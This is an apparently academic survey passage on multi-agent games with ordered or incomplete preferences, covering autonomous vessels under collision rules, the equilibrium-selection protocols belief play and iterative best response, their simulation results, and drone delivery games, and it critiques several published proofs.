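de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, use complete orders in simulated traffic. A car might put the speed limit ahead of reaching its destination on time, for example, and exceed the limit only to avoid a collision. The planner finds the trajectories that do best on the most important goal, then the best of these on the next goal, and so on. Each additional level or vehicle makes the problem much larger. To keep it manageable, the vehicles plan a short way ahead, carry out part of the plan and then plan again.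 They also take turns responding to each other, using past decisions to predict future ones.

A complete order settles the corridor example. The robot leaves the area if clearance ranks second, and squeezes past if staying in the area ranks second. But a designer has to choose an order even if the law gives no reason for one, and no complete order allows a compromise. If an agent can get (3, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 2) on two metrics, all three are undominated when neither metric has priority, but (2, 2) is never best under either complete order. These planners have the advantage that they can choose from a continuous range of trajectories, while posetal games have focused on finite sets.

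Both methods assume that the agents fully know each other's preferences. Lercher and colleagues tried to remove this assumption because an agent's goals are often private or hard to communicate.

### Turning an incomplete law into preferences

An international code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous vessels to follow the international collision rules, which assign duties to pairs of vessels. Some vessels must give way by changing course, and others must stand on, meaning they hold their course and speed. A vessel that meets two others may have both duties at once.

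Lercher and colleagues represent the law as a short guideline that ranks avoiding collisions above giving way and standing on, and leaves those two unranked against each other. A program uses the guideline to derive each vessel's preferences in any encounter. It creates three metrics for every other vessel, one for each concern, so a vessel that meets two others has six metrics. Full compliance scores 0, and worse violations score lower. Doing more than the law requires does not raise the score, so actions that comply fully tie.

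Owners can add private goals, such as a short route, below the legal ones. These goals break ties, but they cannot decide between two duties that the law leaves unranked, because they are less important than either duty. To resolve such a conflict, an owner can rank one duty above the other or combine the two into a single score.

All these changes refine the legal preferences, so they can remove equilibria but never add one. Lercher and colleagues call a combination of actions legal if no vessel could do better by the law's priorities, given what the others do. The legal combinations are therefore the equilibria of the game with legal preferences alone, and every equilibrium of the game with private goals is also legal. Changing a weight, however, can add an equilibrium, as when raising Row's weight on speed from 0.2 to 0.6 replaces Careful/Careful with Fast/Fast.

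In one simulated encounter, three vessels approached each other in a triangle, and the legal game had 102 equilibria. Adding private goals reduced the number to 17. Eleven remained when the vessel Bravo ranked giving way above standing on, and six when the vessel Charlie ranked them the other way around.

Regulators can refine the guideline in similar ways, for instance by ranking duties by vessel type or placing local rules above general ones. If a new priority contradicts an existing one, it creates a cycle, which the method detects. When one vessel in the triangle was fishing, ranking by vessel type cut the legal equilibria from 92 to 50, removing 42 in which a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel. The guarantee covers only changes that make the law more specific, so reversing a priority could create new equilibria.

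### Belief play

The vessels still have to agree on one equilibrium. Lercher and colleagues assume a public score for every combination of actions, called the social metric. In their simulations it measures the vessels' total compliance with the law, with collisions considered first. Their main protocol, belief play, finds the equilibrium with the best score without requiring vessels to state their private goals.

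1. Each vessel sets up its own version of the game, with its true preferences for itself and only the preferences it is sure of for the others. By default, these are the legal ones.
2. It computes the pure equilibria of this game and sends the list to the others.
3. The vessels keep only the combinations that are on every list.
4. They choose the one with the best social score, using a public rule to break ties.

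Lercher and colleagues prove that the third step leaves exactly the equilibria of the true game. Every true equilibrium is on every list, because a vessel's beliefs may omit some of the others' preferences but never include false ones, and omitting preferences never removes an equilibrium. If a combination is on every list, each vessel has checked its own action against its true preferences, so none prefers a different action. The vessels don't need a prior over types like Harsanyi's.

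Suppose the law leaves speed and safety unranked, and Row privately puts safety first. Column knows only Row's legal preferences, and Column's own payoffs are public. Column lists Fast/Fast and Careful/Careful. Row lists only Careful/Careful, because at Fast/Fast Row would switch from (3, 0) to (1, 2). They therefore settle on Careful/Careful. If Column wrongly believed that Row put speed first, Column would list only Fast/Fast, and the lists would not overlap. A vessel that is unsure how another ranks two goals should therefore assume that the other leaves them unranked.

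The true game may also have no pure equilibrium, as when Row's weight on speed is 0.4. The vessels can then fall back on a combination from one of the lists. With the default beliefs, that combination will be legal, but at least one vessel would rather change its own choice.

Belief play only partly hides private goals. Column can see that Row left out Fast/Fast and infer that Row would switch away from it. Vessels may also have a reason to send false lists. Suppose Row has no private priority, so both equilibria belong on both lists, and the social score favors Careful/Careful. If Column leaves Careful/Careful off its list, it gets 2 at Fast/Fast instead of 1. The protocol is therefore not a truthful mechanism, and the proof assumes that everyone follows it.

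### Taking turns to respond

The second protocol, distributed iterative best response, requires less knowledge. The vessels pass around a proposed combination of trajectories, and each replaces its own trajectory with a best response to the rest. If no vessel changes its trajectory, the combination is a true equilibrium. The vessels can repeat this from different starting points and keep the result with the best social score.

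The process may never end. At a weight of 0.4, Row responds to Fast/Fast by switching to careful, Column then does the same, Row switches back to fast, and Column follows, which returns them to Fast/Fast. Lercher and colleagues cite a proof that this cannot happen in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's improvements, but they have not shown that their maritime games are potential games.

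The two protocols make different assumptions about what is public.

| | Belief play | Iterative best response |
|---|---|---|
| Other vessels' private goals | Private | Private |
| Other vessels' legal preferences | Public | Not needed |
| Other vessels' possible trajectories | Public | Only those in the current proposal |
| Social score and tie-breaking rule | Public | Public, to choose between results |

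Both also assume that every vessel follows the protocol and that its private goals refine the law. In belief play, the legal part of the game must be public, including each vessel's type where the law depends on it.

### Seven encounters at sea

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters in which each vessel committed to a whole trajectory in advance. The largest encounter had 164,934 possible combinations of trajectories. In the equilibria that the protocol selected, no vessels collided, but the vessels failed to meet 13 duties.

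| Encounter | Vessels | Unmet duties |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | None |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 to stand on |
| Triangle with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 to stand on |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 to stand on |
| Priority between vessel types | 4 | 3 to stand on, 2 to give way |
| Gauntlet | 4 | 1 to stand on, 1 to give way |

An audit classified all 13 violations as forced, meaning that the vessel could have met the duty, but any improvement on that duty would have meant doing worse on a legal metric of higher or incomparable priority. "Forced" therefore includes choices between duties that the law doesn't rank. In the triangle, for example, each vessel could have stood on, but only by doing worse at giving way.

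The audit could not have found an unjustified violation at an equilibrium, because a vessel that could improve on a duty while doing worse only on less important metrics would strictly prefer to switch trajectories. The result is therefore more a test of the software than of the theory. The audit is still useful because it identifies the duties that conflicted. It covers only the trajectories in the simulation, so a vessel with more options might have avoided a violation.

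In four further tests, one vessel ignored the law and headed straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded legally. An auditor can identify such a defector, without knowing anyone's private goals, by checking whether its trajectory was a legal best response to the others. Lercher and colleagues write in their abstract that this check worked in all tested cases, but it identified only three of the four defectors. It missed Bravo because the law required Bravo to stand on (keep its course and speed), which it already wanted to do. They acknowledge that a vessel like Bravo can steer the others toward an equilibrium it favors without breaking the law, and suggest mechanism design as a remedy.

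They also compared how many messages the protocols send, counting a broadcast to everyone as one message. They tried one, five, ten and 20 starting points for iterative best response. The last column shows the average number of messages per run multiplied by the number of runs.

| Encounter | Belief play | One best-response run | Runs to find the best equilibrium | Messages in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
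| Triangle | 159 | 11.4 | 5 | 57 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 22 | 11.4 | 10 | 114 |
| Priority between vessel types | 124 | 17.6 | 10 | 176 |
| Gauntlet | 271 | 16.8 | Not found in 20 | 336 |

Iterative best response needs far fewer messages if any equilibrium will do. If the vessels must find the best one, it saved messages only in the triangle. In belief play, each vessel has to compute all the equilibria of its version of the game, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vessels.

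### Drones with goals in time

Kulkarni and colleagues study two players who take turns and have goals about the order of events, such as delivering one package before another. Their method adds to each game state a record of which goals the players have met, so that preferences over histories become preferences over final states. Each player may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but both players know each other's preferences.

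One example has two drones, A and B, and three packages on a five-by-five grid, with ten units of time. The drones can exchange packages when they are close, and either can disable the other if they are in the same cell. A's starting cell is fixed, and the designer has to choose the best starting cell for B.

| Preferences | What the drones want | Where B should start |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Both prefer delivering package 1 and another to delivering one package, and do not rank single packages | Any of four cells that allow them to exchange packages and deliver two |
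| Opposed | A wants to make deliveries and B wants to prevent them | Any of three cells from which B can block every delivery |
| Partly aligned | A wants package 1 delivered first, B wants 2 and then 1 | A cell where each needs the other's help and cooperation gives B its preferred order |

When players are aligned, strategies always form an equilibrium if they lead to an outcome that is undominated among all those the players could reach together. Kulkarni and colleagues claim that the converse also holds, but it doesn't. Suppose A can deliver one package alone or hand it to B, who could then deliver two or drop everything. If B plans to drop everything, A does best by delivering alone, and B can't improve the result by changing a plan that is never used. So delivering one package is an equilibrium, although both would prefer two. Subgame perfection would rule it out, because B would not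 want to drop everything once A had handed over the package. A good starting cell therefore makes the best outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

They rank outcomes for opposed players by giving undominated outcomes rank 0, removing them, giving those now undominated rank 1, and so on. They claim that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each guarantees its player the best possible rank. The proof assumes that the two players' ranks add up to the same number for every outcome. This holds when outcomes fall into layers, as they do in the listed comparisons for the drones, but not in general. For example, suppose player A prefers outcome x to y and ranks neither against z, while player B has the opposite preferences. The two players' ranks then add up to 1 for x and for y, but to 0 for z.

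The claim about equilibria also fails. Suppose B can choose x or let A choose between y and z. If B lets A choose and A picks y, neither agent can switch to an outcome it strictly prefers, so this is an equilibrium. Yet A could have guaranteed rank 0 by planning to pick z, because z ranks above y even though A's preferences don't order the two.

Partly aligned players may also need to know each other's attitudes. From one starting cell, drone A can deliver package 1 first without help, while B cannot deliver anything in time. If A is helpful, it also takes package 2 from B and delivers it second, which gives B its second-best result without worsening A's own. If A does not care about B, it has no reason to do this. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, a 2025 follow-up, covers games in which players move simultaneously and chance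 affects the results.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

In the maritime simulations, Lercher and colleagues wrote the preferences themselves, so they knew that each vessel's private goals refined the law. A tester can't check this directly in an agent that has learned its preferences. The tester can use a simulation to prove that the agent's preferences conflict with the law, by finding an encounter in which it does not choose a legal best response. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because an agent can pass while ignoring the law, as Bravo did when the law happened to require what it wanted. The tester therefore needs encounters in which the law and the agent's goals conflict, but may not know those goals well enough to design such encounters.

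A trained agent may also be unable to take part in belief play. A neural network that outputs a trajectory can respond to a proposal with one, which is all that iterative best response requires, but it may have no way to list every combination from which it would not switch.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that simulation can be useful before preferences are settled. In one of its algorithms, agents explore an unfamiliar environment without information about how they will weigh their objectives. If they explore enough, a designer can later compute an approximate version of Shapley's weak equilibrium for any weights. However, the algorithm takes the weights as given, so it cannot be used to infer which weights, if any, describe a trained agent.

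Lercher and colleagues hope that vessels will eventually learn about each other's preferences from behavior, but they do not yet know how to stop the vessels from attributing false preferences to each other. Gaps in a preference ordering make this harder, because a habit can look like a preference. If Row habitually takes the faster of two incomparable options, Column may conclude that Row puts speed first. Column will then leave Careful/Careful off its list of equilibria, although it is a true equilibrium, would appear on Row's own list, and may have the better social score.
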